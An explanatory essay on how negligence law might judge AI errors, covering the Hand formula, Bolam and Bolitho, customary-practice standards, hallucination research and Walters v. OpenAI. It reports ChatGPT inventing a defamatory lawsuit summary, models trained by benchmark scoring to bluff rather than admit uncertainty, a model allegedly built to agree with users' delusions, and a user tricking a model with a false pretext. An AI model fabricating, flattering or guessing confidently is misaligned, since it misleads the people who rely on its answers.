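# When an AI error is negligent: setting a standard of care for systems that will always make some mistakes

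## Why an error is not automatically negligence, and why AI errors persist

Negligence is the part of civil law that makes people pay for harm they cause through carelessness. It applies to drivers, surgeons and factory owners, and also to the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) and the professionals who use it. The standard of care is the level of care the law requires of someone in the defendant's position. Someone who meets the standard and still causes harm is not negligent, and in most cases owes nothing. This rule has long applied to doctors, since even careful doctors sometimes give wrong diagnoses. AI systems that diagnose, advise or decide raise the same problem on a larger scale, because a single system may handle thousands of cases a year and will get some of them wrong however well its makers did their work.

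A hypothetical hospital uses a tool that checks 10,000 head scans a year for bleeding inside the skull. Bleeding is present in 500 of them, and the tool misses 25. One of those 25 patients goes home, collapses and suffers permanent brain damage. The tool was wrong and the patient was harmed, but the patient would still have to prove that somebody was negligent.

### What the injured person must prove

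To win a negligence claim, the plaintiff, the person who sues, must prove four elements. The defendant must have owed the injured person a duty of care. The defendant's conduct must have fallen below the standard of care, which lawyers call breach. The breach must have caused the harm, and the harm must be of a kind the law compensates.

Plaintiffs seldom have trouble establishing a duty of care when the injury is physical. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of American law, Ketan Ramakrishnan describes negligence as covering every activity that poses foreseeable risks of injury to others. But American courts recognise a duty to avoid purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender who had relied on a careless audit recovered nothing from the accountants because it had no special relationship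 with them. Someone who lost their savings through an AI system's mistake might face the same obstacle, but a patient with a brain injury would not.

A claim can fail even when the carelessness is plain, because the carelessness must also have caused the harm. The usual test is whether the harm would have happened "but for" the breach. If surgeons could not have saved the patient even after a prompt diagnosis, the claim over the missed bleed fails.

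The remaining element is breach, which will be the main issue in most disputes about AI errors. Under the standard California instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, jurors "decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted" in the defendant's situation. The missed scan is evidence, but jurors still have to find something that the developer or the hospital did or failed to do, such as testing the tool on too few small bleeds or ignoring radiologists' complaints about it.

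How much care is reasonable? The best-known answer comes from an American judge, Learned Hand, in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). In January 1944 a barge loaded with flour, the *Anna C*, broke loose from a New York pier along with five others. She drifted against a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in her, and she sank. The bargee, her attendant, had left the evening before and was still away 21 hours later. Hand began from the observation that every vessel will sometimes break from her moorings, so that the breaking loose settles nothing. The owner's duty depends on three quantities: the probability of the accident (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L, for loss) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is liable if

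B < P × L

that is, if the precaution costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. Suppose a precaution costs $1,000 and removes a one-in-a-hundred chance of a $500,000 loss. The expected harm is $5,000, and leaving the precaution out is negligent. Against a possible loss of $50,000 the expected harm is only $500, and the same omission is reasonable.

Hand held that the owner should have kept a bargee aboard during the working hours of daylight, and left open whether custom might excuse an absence at night. He also divided the losses by cause. A bargee could not have stopped the barges from breaking loose, so the owner recovered in full for the collision. But a bargee would have found the leak and called two nearby tugs that carried pumps, so the owner bore a third of the loss from the sinking.

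Hand put no figures into his formula, and nobody could have supplied good ones for a barge in a crowded harbour. Developers of AI systems can often measure how frequently a tool misses a bleed and estimate what a further safeguard would cost. This makes the test easier to apply to them and harder for them to avoid.

### Who can be sued

An AI system has no legal personality, so it cannot owe a duty or pay damages. A claim has to name a person or an organisation instead. The main candidates are the developer, who builds the system; the deployer, who puts it into service; and the professional user, who acts on its output. In the head-scan example, these are the software company, the hospital and the radiologist.

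The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms, published on 7 July 2026, is the fullest official treatment of AI errors in English law. The Taskforce, which clarifies how existing law applies to new technology, is supported by the Ministry of Justice and chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos (Fountain Court Chambers, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026). The Statement covers unintended harm. It does not bind courts, but the law firm Mills & Reeve expects it to influence judges, and English courts have so far heard few AI liability cases that could offer other guidance.

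SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's conclusion that England needs no special liability regime for AI. The taskforce defines AI by its autonomy, as seen in outputs that are unpredictable from the inputs, opaque reasoning and limited user control. It sees "no conceptual reason" why negligence could not apply to such a technology. A contract between the parties will usually settle who bears the loss, and if there is no contract, negligence is the main route to a claim.

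The risk of liability differs along the supply chain. Tom Whittaker, a member of the expert group that supported the drafters, reports in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that careless users and developers of narrowly targeted applications are likely to be liable for foreseeable harm. Developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots, are in most circumstances unlikely to be liable for uses that were unforeseeable or had too little testing. The company behind the head-scan tool is therefore at risk of liability. If the hospital had given its scans to a general chatbot instead, the hospital would be the more likely defendant. If the hospital were a National Health Service trust, it could not defend itself in either case by blaming a defect in someone else's software, because a trust cannot delegate its duty to its patients. Professionals may be negligent if they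 use an unsuitable tool, fail to check its output, or fail to use AI where a competent colleague would have used it.

The UKJT's drafters think a defendant will rarely succeed by arguing that the system acted by itself. Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) reports that they compare an autonomous system to a child, whose acts usually do not break the chain of causation even when they are deliberate. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes their conclusion that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for autonomous acts, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. California has barred the defence by statute. Opacity is a more serious obstacle for claimants, because the "but for" test is hard to satisfy when nobody can reconstruct what a better-tested system would have done with the same scan. English courts may then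 ask whether the defendant materially contributed to the harm.

Some injured people will still get no compensation. The Law Gazette reported that a speaker for the Statement acknowledged questions about "liability gaps". One such gap arises when deployment was reasonable but harm follows anyway. Freshfields quotes the drafters as saying that, in the absence of fault, "the risk of harm lies where it falls", which here means on the patient. That result is hard, but English law already reaches it when a careful doctor makes a mistake.

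Product liability is an alternative to negligence that focuses on the product rather than the seller's conduct. In England, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability for defective products, which means a claimant need not prove fault. The Act probably does not cover pure software, though the Law Commission is reviewing the point and the European Union's new Product Liability Directive does cover software. No American state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service. The choice between product liability and negligence affects what jurors consider. Under California's instruction on defective design, they weigh a design's benefits against its risks, including the feasibility and cost of a safer alternative. Ramakrishnan objects that developers discover a model's internal settings through automated trial and error more than they design them. Asking about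 alternative designs can therefore miss the real failure, which may be too little testing or a lapse by the staff who monitor misuse. Defenders of product liability, including the law professor Catherine Sharkey, answer that a plaintiff can also cite choices about training data and testing in a product claim. They are right, as Ramakrishnan grants, but a negligence claim puts those choices to the jury directly.

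### Judging the release instead of the answer

A third possibility is vicarious liability, the rule that makes an employer liable for an employee's wrongs. Several scholars have proposed extending it to AI, so that a developer or user would be liable when a model does something that would be negligent if a person did it. The Taskforce rules this out for English law because there is no other person whose wrong the defendant could be liable for, though an employer remains liable for staff who use AI carelessly. Ramakrishnan argues that courts should not extend the rule to AI even where they are free to.

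The argument uses the example of a user who asks a model whether a certain kind of mushroom is edible. The model says yes, and the user eats one and falls badly ill because the kind is poisonous. In one version, the model made the answer up. A court might call that negligent, by analogy with a professional who invents information for a client. In the other version, the model took the answer from a reference database that its developer had attached to it. The court would then have to ask whether the model was careless to rely on the database, and whether it should have distrusted its own developer. Ramakrishnan contends that it would be absurd if a finding that the model took all due care let off a developer who had carelessly supplied a bad database. The user ate the same mushroom on the same advice in both versions, and the technical difference between them has no bearing on what the developer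 deserves.

In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a user tricks a model into giving instructions for a chemical weapon by claiming to be working on defences against it. The model may have checked as much as a reasonable person would before agreeing, but the developer may still have been careless in failing to run monitoring that would have detected the user's real purpose. The general conclusion is that a court should ask whether the developer behaved reasonably in releasing a model that might do something dangerous, not whether the model "behaves reasonably".

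English drafters have reached much the same conclusion by a different route. Slaughter and May report that, when a chatbot makes a false statement, the Taskforce would have courts look at careless decisions in design, testing and deployment that permitted the output, not the output itself. A Georgia court's 2025 ruling for the developer in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case discussed below, also shows that a false answer alone need not establish fault.

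Ramakrishnan acknowledges that this position has drawbacks. Vicarious liability would give a remedy to someone defrauded by an AI sales agent, whereas negligence currently gives none because the loss is purely financial. Ramakrishnan would have courts widen the developer's duty of care to fill that gap. Focusing on the developer's conduct also means that the plaintiff must find out what happened inside the company, which is expensive and may discourage people with good claims. For blatant malfunctions, such as a chatbot that encourages a child to commit suicide, Ramakrishnan would let the case go to a jury on the model's behaviour alone. Most diagnostic errors are not blatant malfunctions. If a tool finds 475 bleeds and misses 25, whether its release was reasonable depends on how many of the 25 misses anyone could have prevented.

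### Why errors persist

Some errors occur because different cases look alike. Fresh blood and calcium deposits both show up bright on a head scan, and when a spot is small enough, the image may not contain the information needed to tell them apart. A system that receives the same information in two cases must give the same answer in both, so if the correct answers differ, it will be wrong in at least one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the trigram model, an old type of language model that predicted each word from the two words before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" should be followed by "her mind", and "He lost it and was completely out of" by "his mind". The model uses only "out of" to predict the next word, so if the two sentences come up equally often, it must be wrong at least half the time. More training examples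 would not help, but a model that uses the whole sentence can easily get both right. When a developer argues that an error was unavoidable, it may therefore have been unavoidable only for the tool the developer chose.

Rare facts cause errors of another kind. Kalai and colleagues, three of them at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech, asked a leading open model of 2025 for Kalai's birthday, with instructions to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Nothing about a person predicts their birthday, so a model either has met the fact or has not. The paper turns this into mathematics by relating two tasks, producing statements and sorting statements into valid and invalid. Take a language model fresh from its first stage of training, in which it learns to imitate a large body of text. Use the probabilities it assigns as a sorter: count a statement as valid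 if its probability is above a fixed cut-off. Then test the sorter on a mixture, half of it valid statements and half random errors. The result, in simplified form, is

share of the model's output that is wrong ≥ 2 × (share the sorter gets wrong) − corrections

One correction is small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones, as with birthdays, where each person has 364 wrong dates. The other measures poor calibration, the gap between a system's confidence and its actual accuracy, and is also usually small after this first stage. Where there is no pattern to learn, the sorter does little better than guessing and gets about half the mixture wrong, so the lower bound on the model's own errors approaches 100%.

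A companion result covers rare facts such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who showed that the share of observations seen only once is a good estimate of how much remains unseen. All this holds even if the training text contains no mistakes. Real training text contains many, which models also repeat.

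Errors also occur when a system is used on cases that differ from the ones it learned from. Kalai and colleagues mention the question of whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, which a model may get wrong because the question may be unlike most of its training data. The head-scan tool might be used with a new scanner, or on patients older than those whose scans the developer collected. No developer can test for every future change at every hospital, but somebody can check whether the tool still works after the scanner changes.

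Even a system with none of these defects in its training faces a trade-off between missed bleeds and false alarms. A tool like the one in the example gives each scan a score and reports a bleed when the score passes a threshold. Sensitivity is the share of true cases the tool detects, and specificity is the share of healthy cases it clears. As long as the scores of bleeding and healthy patients overlap, a lower threshold catches more bleeds but raises more false alarms. In the invented hospital, with 500 bleeds and 9,500 healthy scans, two thresholds might compare as follows.

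| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95% | 98% |
| Specificity | 90% | 80% |
| Bleeds found | 475 | 490 |
| Bleeds missed | 25 | 10 |
| False alarms | 950 | 1,900 |

Lowering the threshold saves 15 patients a year from a missed bleed but produces 950 extra false alarms, about 63 for each additional bleed caught. If a false alarm takes up $50 of a radiologist's time, B in Hand's formula is $47,500 a year, and the change is required if a missed bleed does more than about $3,170 of harm on average, which it surely does. The defendant would dispute the $50, because radiologists who keep finding nothing may begin to look less closely, and lowering the threshold raises the number of false alarms for every real bleed from two to nearly four. The total number of wrong readings also rises, from 975 to 1,910, so a hospital that judged the tool by its overall accuracy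 would choose the higher threshold, which misses more bleeds. The only threshold sure to miss nothing flags all 10,000 scans, which makes the tool useless.

### Guessing, and declining to answer

Language models have one more source of error, which comes from developers' choices. After the first stage of training, developers refine a model and measure it against standard tests. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues point out that under this scoring, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. A model that guesses someone's birthday has a one-in-365 chance of a point, while a model that admits it doesn't know gets nothing. They examined ten widely used tests and found that nine score this way, while the tenth gives partial credit for admitting uncertainty. They argue that developers who train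 models to do well on these tests are training them to bluff.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper, compares two of the company's models on a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer 52%. A ranking by accuracy puts the older model first, although someone relying on its answers would get nearly three times as many wrong ones.

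It is less certain how far this explains the errors of real systems. Simple arithmetic shows that guessing maximises the score. It is plausible that the scoring of public tests drives what developers do, but the paper contains no experiment in which changing the scoring changed a model, and the two OpenAI models differ in other ways as well. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the point about scoring and adds that the people whose ratings developers use in training often prefer a fluent, confident answer to a hedged one, which also encourages guessing. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a wrong answer need not be a guess. A model may have picked up a common misconception from its training text and repeat it with full confidence, and better scoring for "I don't know" does not directly address that. Tests also mark some correct answers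 wrong because their lists of accepted answers are incomplete.

OpenAI acknowledges that accuracy will never reach 100%, because the available information cannot settle some questions. A system can still avoid giving false answers by abstaining, which means declining to answer because of uncertainty, with or without passing the case to a person. Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial system that would never state a falsehood. It would give correct answers to a fixed list of questions, use a calculator for arithmetic, and say "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would be of little use, and any real system has to balance the errors it makes against the questions it leaves unanswered.

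An injured patient who complains that the tool should have read every scan correctly is demanding something no precaution can achieve. A more workable complaint is that the tool should have sent a doubtful scan to a radiologist, because a court can weigh the radiologist's time against the harm from a missed bleed. That complaint works only if the tool had some sign that the scan was doubtful. If the tool was confident in a wrong reading, the patient will have to look instead at how the developer trained and tested it.

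## Choosing the test: common practice or reasonable care

Suppose the patient's lawyers discover that the developer tested the head-scan tool on only a handful of small bleeds. The developer answers that every company selling such tools does the same. Under a customary-practice standard, a defendant is not negligent if it did what the profession normally does, so that answer is a complete defence. Under the ordinary test of reasonable care, the common practice is only evidence, and the jury may conclude that the whole industry tests too little.

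The choice of test can decide a case even when the figures are the same. If every vendor uses the higher of the two thresholds described earlier, a developer that does the same has followed custom, and under the common-practice test the patients whose bleeds its system missed could not win a claim over the threshold. Under the cost-benefit test, jurors would probably find every vendor negligent, because the burden of using the lower threshold is far smaller than the harm it would prevent.

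### Bolam and Bolitho

English courts start from professional practice when they judge skilled work. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), John Bolam, a psychiatric patient, fractured both hip sockets in a seizure induced by electroconvulsive therapy, which passes an electric current through the brain. The doctor had given him no muscle relaxant, and the nurses had not held him down. Doctors disagreed about both precautions. Some used relaxants routinely, while others thought the drugs' small risk of killing the patient outweighed the small risk of a fracture. Some believed restraint made fractures more likely. The judge told the jury that a doctor who follows a practice "accepted as proper by a responsible body of medical men" is not negligent, even if other doctors take the opposite view. The jury found for the hospital.

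The argument for this rule is that lay people cannot sensibly choose between two respectable medical opinions, and that after an injury they will tend to favour the one the defendant did not follow. But the rule also seems to protect a defendant who can find a few eminent colleagues to defend a bad practice.

The House of Lords, then the highest court, addressed that worry in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). Patrick Bolitho, aged two, was in hospital with croup. He struggled to breathe twice in one afternoon, and each time a nurse called a senior doctor who did not come. He then stopped breathing and suffered severe brain damage. The health authority admitted that the doctor should have come. But she testified that she would not have put a tube into his airway even if she had, and only a tube would have saved him. The court therefore had to decide whether leaving him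 without one would itself have been negligent, and the experts disagreed. The Lords held that a judge need not accept a body of expert opinion merely because sincere experts hold it. The opinion must have a logical basis, and the experts must have weighed the risks against the benefits. A judge may reject it only in the rare case where it cannot withstand logical analysis. The family lost because the opinion against using a tube met that test, as the boy had seemed well between attacks and inserting a tube in a small child has dangers of its own.

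English judges have applied *Bolam* to other skilled occupations, so a developer could try to rely on it. *Bolitho* would then matter more than it does for most doctors, because developers have figures for the errors at each threshold. An expert who defended the higher threshold would have to explain why avoiding 950 false alarms is worth 15 missed bleeds, and could not do so just by saying that everyone uses that threshold.

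### From tugboats to glaucoma

American courts have long given less weight to custom in most industries. The standard authority is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), which Learned Hand decided 15 years before the shipping case that produced his B < P × L formula. In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio receiver. If they had, their masters would have heard the weather forecasts and taken shelter. Only one line routinely equipped its tugs with receivers, but a reliable set cost little. Hand accepted that common practice in an industry is usually reasonable, but said that a whole industry may lag in adopting new devices. Some precautions, he wrote, are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". His ruling was that the tugs were unseaworthy, but lawyers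 cite the case for the general rule in negligence. A patient might one day use the same reasoning against a hospital that refuses to use any AI.

Medicine was the main exception until *Helling v. Carey* (1974) challenged it in Washington State. Barbara Helling had seen two ophthalmologists for years about her contact lenses. By the time they measured her eye pressure, she was 32, had glaucoma and had lost most of her field of vision. Experts on both sides agreed that the profession did not routinely test patients under 40, among whom the disease affects about one in 25,000. The state's Supreme Court held the doctors negligent anyway, without leaving the question to a jury. The test was simple, cheap and harmless, and the judges, citing *The T.J. Hooper*, thought the one patient in 25,000 deserved the same protection as older people.

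*Helling* illustrates what can go wrong when judges override a custom. The court considered the cost of testing one patient, but finding one case takes about 25,000 tests. At an assumed $5 each, that is $125,000, not counting follow-up for healthy people whose pressure happens to be high. That may still be a fair price for saving someone's sight. But the profession's cut-off at 40 may have reflected such a calculation, and the court made none of its own. The state legislature tried to restore the older standard the following year, and few courts elsewhere followed the decision.

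Fifty years later the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, took a more cautious step in the same direction. Its restatements summarise judge-made law and often influence courts but do not bind them. Hall, one of the project's drafters, notes in *Adaptation of Tort Law to Modern Health Care Delivery* that earlier restatements dealt with malpractice in a single section. The *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* now gives medical malpractice its own volume, in which section 5 is headed "Standard of Reasonable Medical Care".

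*A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (Aaron, Robertson and King, 2025) explains that reasonable care now means the skill and knowledge regarded as competent among similar clinicians in comparable circumstances. Prevailing practice still counts as evidence, but a jury may in some cases override it if it falls short of contemporary standards. The change from the older rule is narrow. A habit that most radiologists share, but that few would call competent if asked, should now fail the test even though it passed before. The restatement also endorses practice guidelines based on research, which gives a plaintiff firmer evidence against custom than a hired expert's opinion, though it leaves open what to do about poor-quality guidelines. Aaron and colleagues expect states to adopt the change at different speeds and many courts to keep relying heavily on prevailing practice for now.

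The restatement covers the radiologist and the hospital more clearly than the developer. Hall explains that professional standards apply once someone undertakes a patient's care, and that general negligence law governs until then. A software company that never treats anyone would seem to fall under general negligence law, unless courts decide that building AI is a profession.

### Is AI development a profession?

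In *AI Malpractice* (2024), Bryan Choi, who teaches law and computer science at Ohio State University, begins by asking why malpractice law replaces reasonable care with custom. He argues that courts defer to a profession's custom when three conditions hold together: the work calls for judgment because its science is uncertain, bad outcomes are therefore inevitable, and society needs the service regardless. Without this deference, jurors who see only the patient who died would find fault too easily. Degrees, licences and codes of ethics do not explain the deference, because courts gave it to doctors and lawyers when both occupations had little prestige. A profession may also demand either more or less of its members than a jury would, so the professional standard is not simply a higher one.

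When courts defer to a profession's custom, jurors cannot ask whether the custom itself is sensible. The plaintiff normally needs an expert to prove what the custom is, and following a respectable minority practice is as good a defence as following the majority's. Many states also require a member of the profession to certify that the claim has merit. In exchange, professionals cannot use a contract to escape malpractice liability.

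Choi finds the uncertainty of the work less clear-cut for AI than for ordinary software. A programmer writes each line of ordinary software for a purpose, but a fault may lie on any of the countless paths through the program, so no practical amount of testing can rule faults out. Someone building a neural network chooses its general structure, a learning method and some settings, and training produces the rest. No theory predicts which settings will work best, so developers rely on trial and error and on what worked before, which resembles professional judgment. But the range of sensible settings is fairly narrow, and developers can hold back between a fifth and half of the data, run the finished system on it and count the errors. These counts can mislead, because the held-back data may not resemble the cases the system will meet in use, but they still give a court more objective evidence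 of care than it would have for most software.

Choi has little doubt that even competent AI work will cause some harm, but he thinks AI does not yet meet the condition of necessity. He compares it with early aviation, which the American Law Institute classed as ultrahazardous in 1938 because aircraft were hard to control, crashes were grave, and air travel was neither common nor essential. That classification meant strict liability, which Choi would also apply to AI for now. Once society depends on AI, courts would apply the customary-practice standard to matters on which experts cannot agree, and ordinary reasonable care to those on which they can.

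The judgment about necessity was always the most likely to become outdated. By July 2026, Inforrm, a media law blog, was describing people and organisations as building generative AI into their everyday activities and business processes. But a service can be common without being essential. If the hospital switched off its head-scan tool, radiologists would still read the scans, perhaps more slowly. Ramakrishnan also objects that strict liability takes too little account of the benefits an AI system brings to people other than its developer. Courts applying negligence law can count those benefits when they decide what precautions were reasonable.

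Rebecca Crootof, reviewing the article for Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, agrees with Choi on strict liability for the near term. But she doubts that his conditions specify precisely enough how uncertain the science must be or when a service becomes essential. Judges choose the standard, and later courts may find that precedent hard to undo. She suggests that courts need not judge all of a developer's work by the same standard, since they already apply the ordinary-care standard to a pharmacist who fills a prescription with the wrong drug. This seems the most workable answer. Setting the head-scan tool's threshold calls for judgment, and expert practice is useful evidence about it, but jurors don't need to defer to experts when an employee labels a folder of scans that show bleeding as healthy.

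If the law treated AI developers as professionals, their customs would acquire legal force. Choi sees an opportunity in this, because ethical principles that companies now adopt voluntarily would become enforceable once they were customary. The Jotwell review uses OpenAI to illustrate a drawback. In March 2023 the company published an account of the ways people might misuse its model and of its efforts to prevent this. Under ordinary negligence law, a jury could decide that those efforts were inadequate, or that OpenAI should have released the model less widely. Under a professional standard, OpenAI could credibly answer that it was doing more than most of its competitors. Eight months after the review appeared, a Georgia court accepted an argument much like this one.

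### Walters v. OpenAI

On 3 May 2023 Frederick Riehl, editor of the website AmmoLand, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights organisation, had brought against the attorney general of Washington State. He pasted in parts of the complaint, which ChatGPT summarised accurately, and then gave it a link to the whole document. AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) reports that ChatGPT first replied that it could not open documents on the internet, but after two more attempts produced a made-up summary.

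According to *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (Walters, 2025), ChatGPT described Mark Walters, a radio host, as the foundation's former treasurer and chief financial officer. Its output also stated that the foundation's founder was suing him for embezzling its money, spending it on himself and falsifying records to hide the theft, and included the full text of a complaint. There was no such lawsuit, and Walters had never held either post. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, established within about 90 minutes that the story was false, and he never published it.

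Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and on 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company without a trial. According to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator isn't liable for embezzlement hallucinations that journalist didn't publish*, Walters's lawyer had argued that a prudent person would not release to the public a system that makes up false statements about people. Cason answered that Walters had found no case that held a publisher negligent merely because it knew it could make mistakes. On his theory, she reasoned, OpenAI could not operate ChatGPT without being liable for every false output, however much care it took. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes her calling such a rule strict liability, "not negligence".

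This is a sound answer to the argument Walters made, but it would not answer a more specific one. ChatGPT had correctly told Riehl that it could not open the link, and a plaintiff might have asked why OpenAI had not trained it to keep refusing when he tried again. A developer can take that precaution without withdrawing the product, so requiring it is not strict liability. The ruling also does not imply that releasing a system is always reasonable if its errors are well known. When a tool makes many serious errors and has little use, delaying its release may be the precaution that the cost-benefit test requires.

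Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently. OpenAI's expert, Christopher White, described its efforts to reduce false output as "industry-leading", and Walters did not try to rebut him. Cason relied on those efforts and on OpenAI's repeated warnings to users when she found that the company had taken reasonable care. The legal test she applied also gave her reason to look at industry practice, because it was based on the skill and experience that members of the publisher's profession normally exercise.

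It is unclear how thoroughly the parties had argued the point. Walters told the court that OpenAI had not disputed that it was at least negligent, and Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* quotes a summary of OpenAI's grounds that does not mention ordinary negligence. But OpenAI's lawyers, Gibson Dunn (2025), say they showed that Walters could not prove even negligence, because OpenAI leads the industry, and that the judge adopted all their arguments.

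OpenAI would have won even without the finding on negligence. Cason held that the output was not defamatory, because a reader in Riehl's position, who had seen the warnings and had known ChatGPT to invent things, would not have taken it as fact. She also held that Walters was a public figure, so he had to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk. OpenAI's general awareness that its models invent things did not meet that test, as a commentary for the Dallas Bar Association (2026) explains. Walters had also conceded that he suffered no actual damages, and he had never asked for the retraction that Georgia law requires before a claim for punitive damages. The decision comes from a trial court, so other judges are free to disagree with it.

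These other grounds would do little to help the head-scan developer. A patient with brain damage has plainly suffered harm and need not prove actual malice. Warnings would count for less, since the patient never saw them and the hospital bought the tool to rely on it. Even for chatbots, Inforrm doubts that courts will keep giving disclaimers so much weight as people come to trust AI more.

### When one company sets the custom

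Eric Goldman's blog objects that a company as dominant as OpenAI "essentially sets its own industry standard". It will nearly always meet that standard, while smaller companies with less money may not. Comparing a developer with its competitors is a problem even when no company dominates, because the most careful company in a careless industry may still be careless. AEI defends the ruling, arguing that it encourages developers to warn users and work on reducing errors. It does, but a developer concerned only with the comparison can stop once it is slightly ahead, even if the next safeguard would prevent far more harm than it costs.

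Courts can reject an unreasonable custom, but this helps only a plaintiff who can point to a better practice. *The T.J. Hooper* is clear authority for the power, and under the restatement juries can now sometimes reject even doctors' customary practice. The plaintiffs in *The T.J. Hooper* could point to cheap radios, regular forecasts and one line of tugs that used receivers. Helling's lawyers could name the test that the doctors had left out. Walters had nothing comparable, and a court that rejected OpenAI's practice on his evidence would have been guessing. In England the plaintiff would also have to persuade a judge that the opposing experts' view had no logical basis.

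When one developer dominates, much of the evidence of a better method is inside the company. Some of it may be public, as when the company's later product makes fewer errors. The newer of the two OpenAI models compared earlier declined to answer far more often, which suggests that more abstention was technically possible. Such evidence would help a plaintiff only if the method was available when the harm occurred.

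OpenAI's published account of its model's risks might support its defence under a professional standard, but under ordinary negligence it would help a plaintiff prove that the company foresaw the harm. Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of liability may discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks. That counts against letting jurors treat every safeguard a company has studied as one it had to adopt. It does not justify making custom conclusive, because an industry that investigated nothing would then be the safest from liability.

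Newer lawsuits may test these questions on stronger facts. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to the National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026) describes a complaint filed in San Francisco in April. The plaintiff alleges that OpenAI designed its GPT-4o model to agree with whatever users told it, that the model reinforced her former boyfriend's delusions, and that he then harassed her. She claims the company was negligent in designing and releasing the model. California's standard jury instructions treat custom as a factor to consider, but not as decisive. If her negligence claim reaches a jury, she could concede that OpenAI was as careful as any of its competitors and still argue that it should have tested how the model responds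 to a delusional user.

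## Sorting errors by cause, with methods from diagnostic-error research

Under either legal test, the patient's lawyers need to know why the tool missed the bleed before they can point to a missing precaution or attack an industry's custom. Medical researchers face the same task when they study errors in doctors' diagnoses. They have found that a wrong diagnosis, an injured patient and a careless doctor occur together less often than you would expect from a lawsuit.

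### What counts as a diagnostic error

*Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, 2015) defines diagnostic error as the failure to establish "an accurate and timely explanation of the patient's health problem(s)" or to communicate that explanation to the patient. The definition takes the patient's point of view and does not consider blame. If a radiologist finds a bleed and nobody tells the patient, that is an error. Failing to name a disease that medicine does not yet recognise may also be an error, even if every doctor followed the guidelines.

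Hardeep Singh, a patient-safety researcher, uses a definition closer to the question in a negligence case. The National Academies quote him as saying that a missed opportunity "implies that something different could have been done" to reach the right diagnosis earlier. A reviewer has to identify when this was possible and what evidence was available then. But a missed opportunity is not always negligent, because a reasonable colleague might have missed it too.

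David Newman-Toker, a neurologist at Johns Hopkins, separates failures in the diagnostic process from wrong diagnoses. A wrong diagnosis is a preventable error if the process failed and an unavoidable misdiagnosis if the process was sound. The National Academies call a faulty process that still ends in the right diagnosis a near miss, as when a radiologist overlooks something on a chest X-ray and the family doctor spots it. The patient in a near miss has little to sue over. But if an AI tool misses a bleed and the radiologist catches it, the hospital has learned of a fault that may hurt the next patient, and a jury could later count that knowledge against the hospital.

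For *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (2005), Mark Graber and colleagues collected 100 cases from autopsies, quality reviews and voluntary reports, and sorted the errors by cause. No-fault errors came from things outside anyone's control, such as a disease with unusual symptoms or a patient who gave misleading information. System-related errors came from problems with organisation or equipment, and cognitive errors from faults in a clinician's knowledge, data gathering or reasoning. Only seven cases were purely no-fault. System-related causes contributed to 65 cases and cognitive causes to 74, so 46 must have involved both. The researchers listed 548 factors in the 93 cases with some fault, nearly six per case. The most common was premature closure, in which a doctor settles on a diagnosis and stops considering others.

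Lack of knowledge was uncommon in Graber's cases, but Sánchez (2026) concludes from the wider literature in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, that gaps in knowledge matter about as much as biased reasoning. Graber's seven cases also do not mean that 7% of all errors are blameless, because autopsies and voluntary reports tend to turn up errors that somebody thought worth investigating.

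### How often doctors are wrong

*The frequency of diagnostic errors in outpatient care* (Singh, Meyer and Thomas, 2014) estimates that 5.08% of American adults, about 12 million people, experience an outpatient diagnostic error each year. Nearly all of the estimate comes from a study of 212,165 primary care visits. Software picked out visits after which the patient unexpectedly entered hospital or came back within 14 days. Reviewers then read the records of a sample of these visits and a sample of ordinary ones. They found errors in 20.9% of the visits that preceded a hospital stay, 5.4% of those that preceded a return visit and 2.1% of the ordinary visits.

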